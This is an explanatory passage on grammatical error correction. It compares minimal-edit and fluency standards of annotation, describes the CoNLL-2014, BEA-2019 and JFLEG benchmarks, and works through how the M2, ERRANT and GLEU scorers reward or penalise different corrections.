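# Minimal edits or fluent rewrites: two standards for grammatical error correction

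## What are the two standards of correction, and where did they come from?

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of turning a sentence that contains errors into a correct one. It is part of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and much of the research concerns English written by learners. In an example from *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues), "Travel by bus is exspensive, bored and annoying" becomes "Travelling by bus is expensive, boring and annoying". *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (Davis, Caines and colleagues, 2024) lists instant feedback for learners and automatic essay marking among the uses of GEC.

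Researchers disagree about how much of a sentence a correction system should change. *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the sentence "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." Changing only *shorten* to *shortened* fixes the grammar, but a native speaker would not use *scope* or *our distance* this way. The paper's fluent version is "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us."

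The *source* is the writer's original sentence. A *reference* is a human correction of the source that researchers score a system's output against. An *edit* is a single insertion, deletion or replacement of a span of text in the source. The first correction above contains one edit, and the second contains three if *our distance* → *the distance between us* counts as one. Another reader could reasonably split that change in two, because nothing in the sentence determines where an edit begins and ends.

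*Annotators* write the references, while *judges* compare finished corrections and rank them. Neither group wrote the sources, so their corrections and rankings are not direct evidence of what the writers wanted.

### The two instructions

Sakaguchi and colleagues gave annotators two different instructions for the same 1,312 sentences, which came from the test set of a 2014 competition. One instruction, the *minimal-edit standard*, was to "make the smallest number of changes so that each sentence is grammatical." The other, the *fluency standard*, was to make "whatever changes necessary" for the sentence to look like a native speaker wrote it. The fluency standard also requires corrections to preserve the meaning, although the instruction didn't say so. A second expert checked that the experts' corrections did this.

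The instructions rest on two ideas of correctness, which Sakaguchi and colleagues call "technical grammaticality" and fluency. A text is technically grammatical if it follows an accepted set of conventions, and fluent if it looks and sounds natural to native speakers. A sentence can have one quality without the other. "I don't like this book, it's really boring" is fluent, although the comma splice breaks a rule of written English. "Firstly, someone having any kind of disease belongs to his or her privacy" breaks no such rule, but no native speaker would write it. Fluent sentences are nearly always grammatical, so in practice the fluency standard includes the minimal one and adds to it. Both ideas depend on whose English is the norm. The paper uses Standard Written English, the variety found in schools, business and journalism.

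Three experts, who also wrote the paper, and 14 crowd workers in the United States made the corrections. Each group produced two minimal and two fluent versions of every sentence. Both groups made about two changes per sentence when told to make minimal edits. When told to make the sentences fluent, the experts made about four changes and the crowd workers about seven. Some of the crowd workers' versions differed greatly from the source. Where a learner had written that a genetic disorder "may or may not be" a hereditary disease, one worker wrote that genetic factors "can manifest overtly as disease, or simply be carried", which is good English but arguably makes a different claim.

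Annotators also agreed less often under the fluency instruction. Two experts produced the same correction for 38.7% of sentences under the minimal instruction and for 15.3% under the fluency instruction. For pairs of crowd workers, the figures were 21.8% and 5.9%. So even the minimal standard does not single out one right answer. Half of the experts' identical corrections were sentences that both had left unchanged.

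### Error codes and the smallest span

The minimal standard is the older of the two in GEC, and it grew out of how researchers built collections of learners' writing. The Cambridge Learner Corpus (CLC) was the first large collection with its errors marked. Its makers wanted statistics on learners' errors as a basis for tools to help learners. By 2012 the corpus held 49 million words, about half of them coded for errors, according to *Learner Corpus Linguistics in the EFL Classroom* (Crosthwaite, 2012).

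An article in HLT Magazine describes how the coders work. When a coder finds an error, as in "It depends of the weather", they type an error code, the wrong word *of*, the right word *on*, and the code again. Most of the about 80 codes combine a letter for the kind of error (a wrong form, something missing, something to replace, something unnecessary) with a letter for the part of speech.

The National University of Singapore (NUS) followed a similar plan with the NUS Corpus of Learner English (NUCLE), described in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English* (Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu, 2013). Ten English instructors at the university marked 1,414 undergraduate essays, totalling more than 1.2 million words, and added 46,597 error tags. For each error, they selected a stretch of text, chose one of 27 error categories and typed a correction. Their guidelines were to select the shortest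 stretch needed for each correction, so that the text changed as little as possible.

Codes and small edits go together because each code names one error. Changing *shorten* to *shortened*, for example, fits under "verb form". But if an annotator recasts a whole clause and in doing so repairs an article, a preposition and the word order, no single code describes the change. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that coding therefore pushes annotators towards concrete, easily labelled mistakes and away from considering whether the sentence sounds natural.

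Their own counts complicate this explanation. The minimal-edit annotators of 2016 worked without codes, under an instruction modelled on NUCLE's, yet they changed less than the annotators who had coded the same sentences two years earlier. Annotators rewrote more freely when they were told to write like a native speaker, not simply when the codes were removed. The comparison is loose, because the annotators were different people and NUCLE's categories include redundancy and tone, which invite changes that grammaticality alone does not require. Still, it suggests that asking for the smallest span did at least as much as the labels to keep edits small.

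That request also had a teaching reason. Davis and colleagues cite CLC guidelines (Nicholls, 2003) that corrections should help learners say what they were trying to say, not tell them to say something else. Linguists who study learner corpora have a similar concept, the "target hypothesis", which Meurers discusses. It is the corrected sentence that an analyst assumes the learner was aiming at, and one way to define it is by the minimal change of form.

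Annotators still disagreed when they marked small spans. Before building NUCLE, Dahlmeier and colleagues had three instructors mark 96 essays, with two instructors for each essay. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.39 for whether a word was wrong, and 0.55 for the type of error when both annotators had marked the word. For example, both annotators changed *real* to *reality* in "This phenomenon opposes the real", but only one deleted *the*.

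### From chosen error types to whole sentences

Early GEC research mostly focused on a few types of error. Much of it was done through *shared tasks*, competitions in which several teams run their systems on the same unseen test set. *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) describes the earlier competitions. The 2011 competition, Helping Our Own, nominally included all errors, but nearly all the teams dealt only with articles, prepositions, spelling and punctuation. The 2012 edition was restricted to articles and prepositions. In 2013 the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) took over with five error types: articles or determiners, prepositions, noun number, verb form and subject-verb agreement.

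Error codes suit this kind of work well. A system that corrects prepositions needs a corpus with the preposition errors marked, and each correction is usually a one-word edit.

In the CoNLL-2014 task, systems had to correct all errors at once, classified into 28 types. This made them more likely to encounter errors that interact, which had already been a problem with the five types in 2013. In "Social network plays a role in providing and also filtering information", changing *network* to *networks* means *plays* must become *play*, so a system that checks agreement before noun number cannot produce the correct sentence.

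The other consequence, which matters more for the two standards, is that several of the 28 types are hard to call grammatical. "Tone" covers changing *It's* to *It is*. "Redundancy" covers cutting *the patient's own choice* down to *the patient*, and the organisers give *healthy* → *advisable* as an example of "wrong collocation/idiom". Collocation and idiom made up about 14% of the errors that each of the two annotators marked in the test essays, and were among the largest categories for both. One annotator found 2,397 errors in these essays and the other found 3,331, or 39% more. Some of that gap must come from different ideas of what needs correcting.

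So the task had widened, while the coded data and the scoring method had changed only modestly from the year before. The 2016 argument starts from this mismatch. Labelled edits work well if a system is meant to correct one kind of error and explain it to a learner. But if it is meant to correct the whole sentence, Sakaguchi and colleagues argued, it should work like a proofreader, who would not leave "From this scope" standing. They also objected that annotators agree poorly on codes and that coding is slow. An earlier project had needed 504 hours to collect seven sets of annotations for the 1,312 test sentences. They proposed dropping the codes and collecting whole-sentence rewrites that aim at fluency.

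They conceded that a fluent rewrite does not identify which rule a student broke, so the error types have to be recovered afterwards by automatically comparing the original sentence with the rewrite. They also asserted that language learners ultimately care about fluency. The paper has evidence that judges prefer fluent references to minimal ones, but no learners ranked corrections of their own writing. Its argument is strongest on consistency, because a task that already counts problems of tone and redundancy as errors has no obvious reason to leave unnatural phrases uncorrected.

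### The three English benchmarks

Most comparisons of English GEC systems use three test sets. CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 (Building Educational Applications) are named after the competitions that produced them. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault introduced the third, the JHU Fluency-Extended GUG corpus, in *JFLEG* (2017). They were three of the four people who had argued for fluency a year earlier.

| | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-2019 | JFLEG |
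|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | 50 essays by 25 NUS students, on two topics | 350 texts by 334 learners and native speakers, on about 50 topics | Single sentences by learners taking the TOEFL exam |
| Sentences | 1,312 | 4,477 in the test set | About 1,500 (754 development, 747 test) |
| References per sentence | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Form of correction | Marked spans with error codes; smallest span | Marked spans without hand-assigned codes | Whole-sentence rewrites; natural but "conservative" |
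| Usual label | Minimal | Minimal | Fluency |

The CoNLL-2014 essays answered only two prompts, one about genetic testing and one about social media, which is why so many of the field's stock sentences, including the examples already quoted, concern hereditary disease or Facebook. A lecturer at the university and a freelance linguist marked the essays independently. Later researchers added references for the same sentences, including the eight from 2016.

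Bryant and colleagues designed the BEA-2019 set to be broader. Of its 350 texts, 300 come from Write & Improve, a website where learners around the world, from beginner to advanced level, submit letters, stories and essays for automatic feedback. The other 50 are essays by British and American undergraduates from a corpus called LOCNESS. The organisers explain on the University of Cambridge's *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* page that native students make mistakes too, and that they wanted systems to be tested on the full range of ability.

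Human annotators marked the edits in these texts, and a program later assigned the error types. Davis and colleagues still class the set with CoNLL-2014 as minimal-edit data, so annotators kept making small corrections after they stopped coding error types by hand. The two sets also have a similar density of edits. *The CUED's Grammatical Error Correction Systems for BEA-2019* (2019) reports 2.29 edits per sentence in the CoNLL-2014 references and 1.96 in the BEA-2019 development set, or roughly one edit for every ten words in both. But the mix of edits differs, with the CoNLL-2014 references deleting more than twice as many unnecessary words per sentence. That difference alone can lower the score of a system tuned to one set and tested on the other.

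JFLEG's annotators were 50 crowd workers in the United States who had passed a qualifying test. In an example from the paper, a learner wrote "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it." Minimal edits give "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", while a fluent rewrite, the kind JFLEG was meant to collect, gives "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it."

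On average, JFLEG's corrections differ from their sources by 13 characters, compared with 6 in NUCLE, and 86% of its sentences were changed, compared with 38%. The instruction does not account for all of that difference, because JFLEG draws on a collection of ungrammatical sentences from writers of mixed ability, while NUCLE's students were fairly proficient. Within JFLEG, annotators tended to make more changes to less grammatical sentences.

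The instruction was in any case a compromise. Annotators had to make sentences sound natural to native speakers of American English, but they also had to follow the rule that "your edits must be conservative" and keep the original words, phrases and structure as far as possible. This gave them much less freedom than the 2016 licence to make whatever changes were necessary.

The results match the compromise. Two of the three authors labelled the edits in the corrections of 100 randomly sampled sentences. They counted an edit as minimal if it addressed an immediate error, such as spelling, tense or agreement, in a span of one or two words. They counted it as a fluency edit if it reordered or rewrote a clause or otherwise changed more than two words in a row. Of the corrections, 69% contained at least one minimal edit, 25% contained a fluency edit and 17% contained both. By subtraction, 52%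 had only minimal edits and 8% had only fluency edits. The sample is small and the labels come from the people who built the corpus, but the difference is large enough that a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse it.

Napoles and colleagues found that where the source sounded awkward, annotators used a fluency edit only 38% of the time, and 23% of the corrections in the sample still sounded awkward to the two authors. The supposedly minimal CoNLL-2014 references, on the other hand, contain changes of idiom and tone. Davis and colleagues say that the two methods of annotation are not completely separable, and the benchmarks support this. The minimal and fluency standards are the ends of a range, and each test set covers part of it. For example, one JFLEG source reads "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly." Its human correction, "First, an advertisement made me buy something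 unplanned", could appear in either kind of benchmark.

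## How do M2, ERRANT and GLEU score a correction?

A system's score depends on both the references and the program that compares its output with them. By convention, researchers use M2 to score systems on CoNLL-2014, ERRANT on BEA-2019 and GLEU on JFLEG. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) attributes these pairings largely to history, because ERRANT and GLEU did not exist when the CoNLL-2014 competition ran. JFLEG is the benchmark closest to the fluency standard, and its scores differ from CoNLL-2014 scores in both the references and the method of counting.

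M2 and ERRANT compare edits, while GLEU compares short runs of words. The sentence about social media is enough to show how each works:

- **Source:** From this scope, social media has shorten our distance.
- **Minimal correction:** From this scope, social media has shortened our distance.
- **Fluent rewrite:** From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us.

Either correction can play the part of the system's output, with the other as the reference.

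### Precision, recall and F0.5

If an edit in the output also appears in the reference, it is a *true positive* (TP). A system's edit that is not in the reference is an *unmatched edit*, and the metrics count it as a *false positive* (FP) whether or not it is a good correction. A reference edit that the system did not make is a *false negative* (FN). The scorer adds up these counts over the whole test set and computes two proportions:

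- **Precision**, P = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the system's edits that match the reference.
- **Recall**, R = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of the reference's edits that the system made.

The usual way to combine them is an F-score, whose general form is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R). With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the score is called F1. GEC researchers use β = 0.5, which favours precision:

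F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Suppose the system produces the fluent rewrite and the reference is the minimal correction. The rewrite has four edits: *scope* → *perspective*, *shorten* → *shortened*, *our* → *the*, and the insertion of *between us*, counted as one edit. The reference contains only *shorten* → *shortened*. Precision is therefore 1/4, recall is 1, and F0.5 is 0.29.

When the roles are reversed, the system makes the minimal correction and the reference is the fluent rewrite. The system's only edit matches, so precision is 1, but the reference has four edits, so recall is 1/4. F0.5 is 0.625, more than twice the score in the first case. The two sentences differ by the same three edits in both cases, and F1 would be 0.40 either way. F0.5 therefore penalizes a system more for making extra edits than for missing edits.

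Researchers usually say that F0.5 gives precision twice the weight of recall. The formula looks harsher when written in terms of edits:

F0.5 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FP + FN)

In the denominator of F0.5, one unmatched edit counts as much as four missed ones. On a large test set, making one more edit raises the expected score only if the edit's chance of matching the reference is greater than 0.8 times the current F0.5. The best CoNLL-2014 score in the 2022 survey is 69.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100). At that score, an extra edit needs a 56% chance of matching, compared with 35% under F1. A developer who wants a high F0.5 should therefore hold back edits that an annotator probably didn't make, including many that would improve the sentence.

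The CoNLL-2014 organisers introduced this weighting to GEC. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) gives two reasons for it. In practical use, missing an error does less damage than making a wrong correction, and learners should receive as little incorrect feedback as possible. Both reasons concern wrong corrections, but the formula penalises any correction that doesn't match a reference. If *scope* → *perspective* is a good correction, neither reason applies to it, yet it still counts as a full false positive.

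### M2: choosing the edits that fit the reference

A GEC system usually outputs a corrected sentence without a list of edits, so the scorer has to infer the edits, and often more than one set fits. Dahlmeier and Ng (2012), in *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, give an example from the Helping Our Own competition, where the source was "Our baseline system feeds word into PB-SMT pipeline" and a system wrote "feeds a word". The official scorer extracted this as the insertion of *a*, but the annotator had marked it as *word* → *a word*, so the scorer found no match and counted a correct answer as an error.

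Their solution was M2, short for MaxMatch, which consults the reference before it settles on the edits. It works in four steps.

1. The scorer finds the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the source into the output. Several sequences may tie for the smallest number, and it keeps them all as paths through a network, the *edit lattice*. Each link in the network inserts, deletes, replaces or keeps one word, and has a cost of 1.
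2. It adds links that join neighbouring steps into longer edits, such as *word* → *a word*. A joined edit may include unchanged words, but by default no more than two, so that an edit can't grow to cover the whole sentence. The cost of a joined link is the sum of its parts.
3. It looks for links that match a reference edit in both position and wording, and changes their cost to a large negative number. This number is −(u + 1) × |E|, where u is the limit on unchanged words and |E| is the number of links. The example has 15 links and a limit of 2, which gives −45.
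4. It finds the cheapest path from the beginning of the sentence to the end, and counts the edits on that path.

The negative weight on each match is so large that the path with the lowest total weight always has as many matches as possible, as Dahlmeier and Ng prove. When they rescored the best runs of five teams from the competition with M2, every team's score rose. For the highest-scoring team, M2 found 155 valid edits, compared with the official scorer's 141, and F1 rose from 21.12 to 23.00.

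If a sentence has several sets of reference edits, M2 tries each set and keeps the one that gives the best result. The documentation for NUS's *M2Scorer* illustrates this with the fragment "The dog." One annotator changes *dog* to *dogs* and another leaves it alone. A system that also leaves it alone is not penalized, because the scorer uses the second annotator's edits. If a test set held both the minimal and the fluent correction of the social media sentence, either output would get full marks. The conflict between the standards affects the score only when the references represent just one of them or are too few to include the system's wording.

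When two paths have equally many matches and are otherwise tied, Dahlmeier and Ng favour the one with fewer links, so M2 tends to join unmatched edits that lie close together. In the fluent rewrite, only one unchanged word, *distance*, separates *our* → *the* from the insertion of *between us*, so M2 would join them into *our distance* → *the distance between us*. The edit *scope* → *perspective* is too far away to be joined to them. The rewrite would then have three edits, with a precision of 1/3 and an F0.5 of 0.38 instead of 0.29.

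When the fluent correction is the reference instead, the number of reference edits depends on the annotator, because M2 uses the edits as annotated. The minimal correction scores 0.625 if the annotator marked four edits in the fluent reference, and 0.71 if they marked *our distance* → *the distance between us* as a single edit.

In *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*, Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) consider this joining a flaw. In their example, a system wrongly changes *is* to *are* and *cat* to *cats* in *is a cat*, and M2 counts the two mistakes as the single edit *is a cat* → *are a cats*. They conclude that M2 inflates scores slightly. Long deletions benefit too, because removing a whole phrase counts as one edit. Sakaguchi and colleagues also mention this weakness. For example, the output "Social media has shortened our distance"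 fixes the verb but drops the awkward opening. Against the minimal reference, it has one matched and one unmatched edit, which gives an F0.5 of 0.56. The rewrite, which repaired the opening instead of deleting it, gets 0.38.

### ERRANT: the same rules for output and reference

ERRANT (the ERRor ANnotation Toolkit), which Bryant and colleagues introduced in 2017, also computes F0.5 from matching edits. Unlike M2, it extracts the edits without looking for the best fit to the reference. It applies the same procedure to the source and output as to the source and reference, then compares the two lists of edits. An output edit matches a reference edit if both cover the same source words and make the same correction.

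The extraction method comes from *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments* (Felice, Bryant and Briscoe, 2016). It first aligns the two sentences, pairing each word with the word that most likely replaced it. It penalises a substitution less if the two words share a *lemma* (dictionary form), belong to the same part of speech or have similar spellings. *Shorten* and *shortened* meet all three conditions, so pairing them carries a very small penalty. An ordinary alignment penalises all substitutions equally, so it may pair unrelated words. The method also detects words that have changed places, which an ordinary alignment would treat as deletions and insertions.

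Next, rules determine which neighbouring changes belong together. For example, *wide spread* → *widespread* is one edit, although it changes two source words. Bryant and colleagues report that the edits extracted this way agree with human-marked edits at an F1 of 80–85% on several datasets.

These rules matter more than they might seem to. *edit extraction*, the documentation for the alignment program, lists simpler strategies that a user can choose instead, such as merging nothing or merging all adjacent changes. Applying them by hand to the fluent rewrite, with the minimal correction as the reference, gives quite different results:

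| How changes are grouped | Edits in the rewrite | Matched edits | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separately | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| ERRANT's default rules | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| M2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| All adjacent changes merged | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the system's *shorten our* → *shortened the* becomes a single edit, which doesn't match the annotator's *shorten* → *shortened*. The system corrected the verb as the annotator did, but gets no credit because it also changed the next word. ERRANT's default rules avoid this here by keeping neighbouring one-word replacements separate. Still, a rewrite is more prone to this problem than a minimal correction because more of its changes are next to each other.

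Finally, ERRANT assigns each edit a type. About 50 hand-written rules sort edits into 25 main types, such as noun number, preposition and spelling, and most types also carry a label for whether something was missing, unnecessary or needed replacing. The rules run in a fixed order. For a verb, they check whether the two versions differ only in capital letters, then whether the original is a real word, then whether the lemma is the same. If it is, the rules for form, tense and agreement follow. *Shorten* → *shortened* is a verb form error because the lemma is the same and one side is a participle.

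Because the rules need no hand-assigned codes, a researcher can compute F0.5 for each type of error in any English test set. Bryant and colleagues asked five GEC researchers to rate the types that ERRANT gave to 200 edits, and each rated at least 95% of them "Good" or "Acceptable". Most of the bad ratings came from mistakes in the automatic grammatical analysis. The types suit small errors better than rewriting. Paraphrases such as *at his best* → *well* go into a category called "Other", along with everything else that fits no rule.

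The overall score counts every edit once, regardless of its type. When Bryant and colleagues applied both scorers to the 12 systems from CoNLL-2014, ERRANT's scores were generally lower. The University of Cambridge's team, for example, scored 37.3 with M2 and 33.4 with ERRANT on the same human-marked references. The gap comes from the scorers rather than the system, which is why the 2022 survey warns against comparing M2's F0.5 with ERRANT's.

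Replacing the human-marked edits in the references with automatic ones made less difference, and Bryant and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the scores. But it reversed the order of the top two teams with either scorer. The references still contained the same corrected sentences, so the grouping of edits alone changed which of two teams with close scores came first.

### GLEU: comparing runs of words

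GLEU needs only the source, the output and a corrected reference sentence, without any edits. It adapts BLEU, a standard machine translation metric that measures how many *n-grams* an output shares with a reference. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or punctuation marks, so *social media has* is a 3-gram. According to the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), researchers developed GLEU because a system may produce a fluent, acceptable correction whose edit boundaries don't match those in the reference.

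BLEU alone would be a poor metric for GEC because most words in a faulty sentence are already correct, so an output that changes nothing shares most of its n-grams with the reference. GLEU therefore subtracts a penalty for n-grams that appear in both the source and the output but not in the reference.

The version in use comes from Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2016), in *GLEU Without Tuning*. Let c, s and r be the number of times an n-gram occurs in the output, the source and the reference. The precision for n-grams of length n is

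pₙ = Σ [min(c, r) − max(0, min(c, s) − min(c, r))] / Σ c

where both sums run over all the different n-grams in the output. The first term in the brackets counts matches with the reference. The second counts leftovers from the source. GLEU combines the precisions for lengths 1 to 4:

GLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a *brevity penalty*, which stops a system from raising its score by leaving words out. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / output length).

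The figures below compare the untouched source with the fluent rewrite, using the minimal correction as the reference. Punctuation marks count as words, so the source has 11 words and the rewrite has 13.

| Length of n-gram | Untouched source | Fluent rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10 − 1) / 11 = 0.82 | 9 / 13 = 0.69 |
| 2 | (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60 | 5 / 12 = 0.42 |
| 3 | (6 − 3) / 9 = 0.33 | 3 / 11 = 0.27 |
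| 4 | (4 − 4) / 8 = 0 | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |

For single words, everything in the source matches the reference except *shorten*, which loses a match and incurs a penalty. The rewrite has no penalty, but four of its words (*perspective*, *the*, *between* and *us*) are not in the reference. The source scores higher for sequences of one, two and three words, even though only the source contains the error.

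On this sentence alone, the final score goes the other way. The zero in the last row makes the whole product zero, so the source gets 0 and the rewrite 0.35. But GLEU is a score for a whole test set, and it adds up the n-gram counts of all the sentences before it divides. Imagine a set with nine more sentences of 11 words, all correct and all left alone by the system. By the published formula, the ten sentences together then score as follows:

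| Output for the social media sentence | F0.5, minimal reference | GLEU, minimal reference | F0.5, fluent reference | GLEU, fluent reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Fluent rewrite | 0.29 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untouched source | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.86 |

With the minimal reference, the untouched source now scores slightly higher than the rewrite on GLEU, but 0 on F0.5. The GLEU order could reverse, for example, if the system's outputs were shorter than the references overall, because the rewrite's two extra words would then reduce the brevity penalty.

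Napoles and colleagues ranked the outputs of 12 CoNLL-2014 systems along with the uncorrected source. M2 ranked the source last, because its F0.5 score is zero for unchanged text and above zero for any system with at least one matched edit. GLEU ranked the source 11th of 13, above two systems whose changes made the text worse by that measure.

The table also shows that when each correction is scored against the other as the reference, GLEU favours the fluent rewrite, whereas F0.5 favours the minimal correction. The fluent rewrite gets a GLEU score of 0.93 against the minimal reference, and the minimal correction gets 0.90 against the fluent one. The formula as rewritten in the software library *gec-metrics* (2025) explains why. A new n-gram that the reference lacks only enlarges the denominator. A leftover n-gram that the system should have changed enlarges the denominator and is also subtracted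 from the numerator, so it lowers the score more. The brevity penalty also lowers the minimal correction's score here, because that correction is two words shorter than the fluent reference. GLEU therefore suits references that make extensive changes, although a rewrite can still lose points when the reference is minimal.

GLEU also handles multiple references differently. The first version, from 2015, pooled the n-grams of all the references. As researchers added references, the pool came to include more of the source's own n-grams, so the penalty shrank and they had to adjust a weight to compensate. The 2016 version picks one reference at random for each sentence and averages the scores from 500 such rounds. M2 and ERRANT use the most favourable reference, so an output that matches any one reference perfectly gets full marks. Under GLEU, it gets full marks only in the rounds that pick that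 reference. If the social media sentence had both a minimal and a fluent reference, the ten-sentence set would average about 0.95 with the minimal correction and 0.96 with the rewrite.

### Validity and seriousness

All three programs score edits only by comparison with the references, so they cannot distinguish a valid unmatched edit from an invalid one. If a system changes only *scope* to *perspective*, its F0.5 against the minimal reference is 0, the same as for a system that does nothing or one that changes *scope* to *banana*. GLEU also gives *perspective* and *banana* equal scores, because neither word is in the reference.

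In *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) object that existing metrics mark an edit as incorrect purely because its wording differs from the reference, even if its effect on the meaning is right. Their metric, UOT-ERRANT, uses a language model to represent each edit as a list of numbers, obtained by comparing the corrected sentence with a version that lacks only that edit. It then gives partial credit according to how closely the system's edits resemble those in the reference. This should help a system that writes *viewpoint* where the reference has *perspective*. It can help much less when the annotator left *scope* alone, because the reference then has no similar edit to compare.

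The programs also don't account for how serious an error is. Suppose a system corrects the verb but adds a *not*: "From this scope, social media has not shortened our distance." The sentence now means the opposite of what the writer intended. Under M2, it has one matched and one unmatched edit, for an F0.5 of 0.56 against the minimal reference. In the ten-sentence set, its GLEU is 0.97. The fluent rewrite keeps the meaning but scores lower on both, with an F0.5 of 0.38 and a GLEU of 0.93.

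Missed errors have the same problem. Failing to add a missing comma and failing to fix an error that makes a sentence incomprehensible can each count as one false negative. The 2022 survey describes GoToScorer, which weights edits by giving more credit for corrections that fewer systems made. These weights measure how difficult an error is for a particular group of systems, so they change when the group does. They do not measure how much the error matters to a reader, and the survey lists the gravity of errors as an unsolved problem.

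## When is a valid correction counted as an error?

An unmatched edit can be a different repair of a real error, an optional improvement to text that was already correct, or a change that does harm. M2 and ERRANT penalise all three alike:

| Kind of edit | Source | Reference | System's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative repair | a day habit | a daily habit | an everyday habit |
| Optional improvement | help build | no change | foster |
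| Harmful change | our relatives | no change | their relatives |

The edits to *day habit* and *help build* come from *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the edit to *our relatives* comes from *CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Both papers propose ways to tell such edits apart.

The standard determines whether an edit repairs an error or only improves correct text. Changing *scope* to *perspective* is a repair if the sentence has to sound native, but optional if it only has to be grammatical. Changing *our relatives* to *their relatives* is harmful under both standards because it changes who the sentence is about.

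### How far human correctors differ

Alternative repairs matter because annotators often choose different ones. In the experiment by Sakaguchi and colleagues, two experts making minimal edits made exactly the same changes to a sentence only about one time in five, and they agreed even less often when asked to edit for fluency.

On average, the two experts' fluent rewrites differed more from each other than from the learner's sentence. Turning one rewrite into the other took 5.1 changes, while turning the learner's sentence into either rewrite took about four. The experts' minimal corrections differed by 1.7 changes.

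When a sentence has several errors, the possible corrections for each one multiply. One of the paper's examples begins "As the development of the technology" and later has "becomes more and more significant role in the whole world", referring to social media. The opening could become *With the development of technology*, *As the technology develops* or *As technology develops*. The verb phrase could become *plays a more and more significant role* or *becomes more and more significant*. Together these choices give six corrections, or 12 if an annotator may also cut *whole*.

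In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* (2015), Bryant and Ng measured how much such differences lower a human corrector's score. They used ten annotators' corrections of the 50 CoNLL-2014 essays: the two official sets, one by Bryant, and seven by people hired through an online agency. The ten annotators gave nine different versions of "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today", including *plays an important role*, *plays a vitally important role* and *is playing a vital important role*, and one annotator changed nothing. Over all the essays, the number of edits per annotator ranged from 2,391 to 5,560.

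Bryant and Ng argue that agreement statistics are less informative when a sentence can have several correct answers. They therefore used M2 to score each annotator as if they were a system, with the other annotators as references. They scored the best systems from the 2014 competition, including the University of Cambridge's, in the same way. The table gives average F0.5 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

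| Number of references | Human corrector | Cambridge system | System as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 72% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% |

With two references, as in CoNLL-2014, a human corrector scores about 57. The second reference adds almost 11 points to the human score, but the ninth adds only one. With a single reference, the Cambridge system scored from 23.7 to 30.7 depending on the annotator, and its lowest score was against the annotator who had made the fewest edits.

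Bryant and Ng proposed reporting a system's score as a share of the human score, as in the last column. They also found that annotators agree more when an error has few possible corrections. A noun's number can usually change in only one way, by adding or removing an *-s*, while a badly chosen word may have many replacements.

### Why more references help only partly

This difference between error types is a problem for the proposed ratio. If references miss many good word choices but few good noun endings, a system that corrects only noun endings is penalized less than one that corrects everything. Choshen and Abend (2018) made this objection in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* and tried to estimate how many corrections the references miss.

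They took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the CoNLL-2014 test set and asked crowd workers to correct them only where necessary, not for style. From the workers' answers, they estimated how many different corrections people would produce for each sentence, including ones no worker had written.

| Probability that an annotator writes the correction | Average number of such corrections per sentence | Their combined probability |
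|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| At least 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any | 1,351.24 | 100% |

A quarter of the time, then, an annotator writes a correction that fewer than one annotator in a thousand would choose. The total of 1,351 is extrapolated from a small sample, so it is much less certain than the figures for common corrections. When three other people judged whether corrections were valid, they accepted 78% of even the rarest, so although some rare corrections are bad, mistakes by crowd workers do not explain most of the variety.

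Choshen and Abend then imagined a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction and picks each one as often as people do. Even with 20 references per sentence, its output would exactly match one of them only about half the time, and a 21st reference would raise that rate by 0.4 percentage points. With two references, its F0.5 would be 42.

That is well below the 57 that Bryant and Ng found for human correctors. The lower figure comes from crowd workers' corrections of short sentences, with edits inferred by a program, so it may underestimate trained annotators. Choshen and Abend point out that two systems from 2016 had already scored above 42, which would put them at more than 100% on the ratio scale. The 2022 survey's best CoNLL-2014 score, 69.5, is above both estimates. A system can score this high without correcting better than a person if it mostly makes changes that annotators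 tend to agree on.

Choshen and Abend also show when it pays a system to leave a suspected error alone. They compare the system's chance of matching a reference if it edits a phrase with its chance if it does nothing. Doing nothing is the better choice when

P(valid correction) × P(coverage) < 1 − P(real error)

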